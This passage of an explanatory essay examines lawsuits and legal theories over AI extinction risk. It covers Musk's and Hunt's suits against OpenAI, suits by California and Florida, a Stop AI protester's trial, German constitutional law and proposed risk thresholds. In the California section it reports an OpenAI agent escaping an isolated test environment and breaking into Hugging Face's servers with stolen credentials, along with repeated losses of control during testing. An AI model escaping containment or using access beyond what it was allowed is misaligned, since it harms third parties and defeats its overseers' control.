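The objector would first have to show a credible threat. Wagner had every official reviewer against him, but this plaintiff could quote the company's own leaders. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* mentions that Altman signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also quotes his remark from 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", while conceding that he was probably joking. (Florida's lawyers quote the same remark without the "sort of" and insist that it is no joke.)

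Such statements would help the plaintiff, but they are about AI in general, and the court would have to rule on one model. The company could respond with a report that rates that model's risk as low. The judge would then have to decide whether a "low" risk of killing everyone is a credible threat, which the collider rulings do not settle. The plaintiff would probably get further than Wagner did but might still fail.

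One American judge has already been reluctant to hear evidence about extinction from AI. Elon Musk sued OpenAI for turning a charity into a profit-making business, and his lawyers wanted the computer scientist Stuart Russell to testify about the dangers of AI. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited him to "the risks I've found credible". Musk's lawyer objected that the jury would not hear about scientifically accepted risks. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the judge made clear early on that she did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Fortune (2026) reports that the court dismissed the claims. The ruling on Russell is only weak evidence of how a court would handle a case about extinction risk, because Musk's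 case was about a charity's money and the judge could treat extinction as a distraction.

Finding a defendant would be much easier than it was for Wagner. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and has no immunity, so a court could order it to stop. The company would probably reply that stopping one developer would not remove the danger while others carried on. Wagner lost partly because no order he could get would have stopped the collider. But this objection might fail, because in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a 2007 climate case, the Supreme Court accepted that a plaintiff may sue to reduce a danger that no single order could end.

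The environmental law that Wagner relied on covers federal actions, so it would not apply to a private company training a model with its own money. An objector can sue under state law instead. In 2025 Hunt, a Hawaii resident and AI safety advocate, sued OpenAI in the federal court that had dismissed Wagner's case. Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) lists five claims, all under state law, including public nuisance and negligent design. Federal courts can hear state-law claims between citizens of different states, so Hunt did not have to show any federal involvement. He had already tried and failed to get safety legislation introduced in Hawaii.

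Hunt asked the court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company put safety measures in place. According to Midpage, he alleged harm to the whole state's economy, culture and safety, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction and for failure to state a valid claim. Hunt does not seem to have obtained the injunction.

Public nuisance is an awkward claim for someone who fears extinction. In most states, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a different kind of harm than everybody else, and extinction would harm everybody in the same way.

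### Why states are better placed to sue

A state attorney general can sue over a public nuisance on the public's behalf, and state courts do not have to apply the federal rules on standing. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

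The case is mainly about past events. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California also alleges OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI then obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that since July it had strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

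Florida's case is also about present harm, including suicides, mass shootings and children's dependence on ChatGPT. The state quotes OpenAI's warnings about extinction to show that the company knew its technology was dangerous, but it does not ask the court to decide whether AI might kill everyone.

If California wins, a judge could control how OpenAI tests its models without having to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Critics of the colliders never had this option, because RHIC and the LHC had not caused the kind of harm they feared. But a state has to wait for an accident before it can take this route, and the first accident with a much more capable system might be too large to recover from.

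### A criminal defence based on extinction

Members of Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco area, have tried to put the risk of extinction before a criminal court. The group announced that two members due to stand trial in January 2025 would plead necessity, "because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone". This defence excuses a crime committed to prevent something worse. But the first member to stand trial in San Francisco was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher.

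On 22 February 2025 protesters chained and locked the front door of an OpenAI office, and Kaufmyn sat in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors* reports that the police offered to let the group continue protesting a few feet away on the public sidewalk, but the protesters refused to move.

Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity and had subpoenaed Altman to testify. A court threw out the subpoena in December 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. A jury convicted Kaufmyn of four offences in June 2026. She was sentenced to 14 days and expected to serve about half.

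ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report whose title means "First in the world", has it that the jury was not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law. The district attorney's announcement does not mention necessity, so the jurors may have rejected the defence or may never have had the chance to consider it. The plea would have been hard to win in any case, since courts usually want an immediate danger and no lawful way to prevent it. Blocking a door for a few hours also does very little to prevent extinction. The verdict therefore shows almost nothing about how a court would judge the danger itself.

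### A German complaint

A German objector would start from a stronger position than Schröter did. This is also an inference, because the Constitutional Court's 2010 order concerned only the collider.

Warnings from leading AI researchers would probably be coherent and technical enough to satisfy the court, and scientists are discussing how a catastrophe might happen. In 2010 the judges let the government side with a large majority of physicists against a few dissenters, but no such majority of AI researchers holds that extinction is impossible. The AI dispute is closer to the old cases about nuclear power stations, where everyone accepted that there was a danger to control.

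A catastrophe with a 1% chance could hardly count as "practically excluded". The government could argue that current models are too weak to destroy humanity, but nobody can say that about systems more capable than people.

The objector would find it harder to invoke the duty to abstain, which applies only if the state takes part. Germany helped build the LHC through CERN, but it does not run a leading AI company. The duty might apply if a ministry paid for the training of a dangerous system, but probably not if it only bought access to a chatbot.

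Otherwise the government would only have to show that it had taken suitable precautions, and it would point to the AI Act. The objector could reply that the Act does not stop a Californian company from building whatever it likes in California, but a German court could not stop the company either. At most, the objector could realistically hope for a court order requiring the government to obtain a proper expert analysis.

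### The levels of risk people have proposed

Scott Aaronson's limit is the loosest of those proposed. He would accept up to a 2% risk, or 160 million expected deaths among eight billion people, in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. AI Impacts points out that the median researcher put the chance of a catastrophe higher, at 5 to 10%. Someone who believed those figures and shared Aaronson's limit would have to oppose building advanced AI, even if it were certain to provide the answers.

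Aaronson was describing a personal preference, and nobody has given him or anyone else the right to accept such a bargain for the whole world. His 2% was also conditional on getting the answers to humanity's greatest questions. No company can promise those, so the figure does not apply to an ordinary product launch.

Price's much stricter limit, one in ten million, comes from the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. But passengers choose to fly, and nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe. It is also unclear what the AI equivalent of one flight would be. If the limit applied to each new model and companies released 100 models a year, the yearly risk could be as high as one in 100,000, or 80,000 expected deaths a year. A limit for AI would therefore have to cover all companies together over a fixed period, and somebody would have to divide it among them.

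A limit on risk also means little if the people bound by it estimate the risk themselves. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing a shuttle. Price recalls that NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100 launches when the physicist Richard Feynman asked them after the *Challenger* disaster.

### Does the LHC count as permission?

The LHC can look like a useful precedent for AI companies. Nobody held a worldwide vote on it, and the German judges expected citizens to bear the residual risk. Requiring everyone's consent would let one person veto any experiment. On this view, ordinary institutions may accept a small risk on everyone's behalf, and people who want to delay AI should also count deaths from diseases it might have cured.

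The opposing view is that the authorities allowed the LHC because they believed it posed no risk at all. The German judges' term "residual risk" does not cover a danger that many experts in the field consider real. Allowing a collider that physicists thought harmless cannot justify running an AI system that its builders think has a 1% chance of killing everyone.

The second view fits the record better. CERN and its member states in effect accepted some risk, since the safety argument might have been wrong, but they never claimed a right to accept a known risk. By the same reasoning, if a company could show that a catastrophe from a particular AI model was practically excluded, the LHC would be a fair precedent for releasing the model without asking everyone.

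The LHC disputes offer no precedent for the argument that delaying advanced AI would lose lives, since nobody expected the LHC's collisions to save any. About 60 million people die each year. The table assumes that advanced AI would prevent a certain share of those deaths as soon as it arrived, and that a one-year delay would postpone this by a year. The last column shows how much that delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction, in a world of eight billion people, to save as many expected lives as it lost.

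| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost in a year's delay | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.0075 percentage points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| All | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |

Even if AI would end all death at once, it would be worth waiting a year to reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.2%. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, because extinction would prevent them from living. But if researchers learned nothing during the year, more people would die for no benefit, and if only the careful companies waited, the risk might rise. Disagreement about delay is therefore mostly about how the time would be used.

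This calculation also ignores consent. Someone who is dying has much more to gain from haste than a healthy child, and neither has a vote on a company's board. Astronomers have faced the same problem in deciding whether to send messages to possible alien civilizations, which might be hostile. AI Impacts reports that in 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a rule that this decision "should be made by an appropriate international body, broadly representative of Humankind". The rule was never adopted, and people were still sending messages in 2017.
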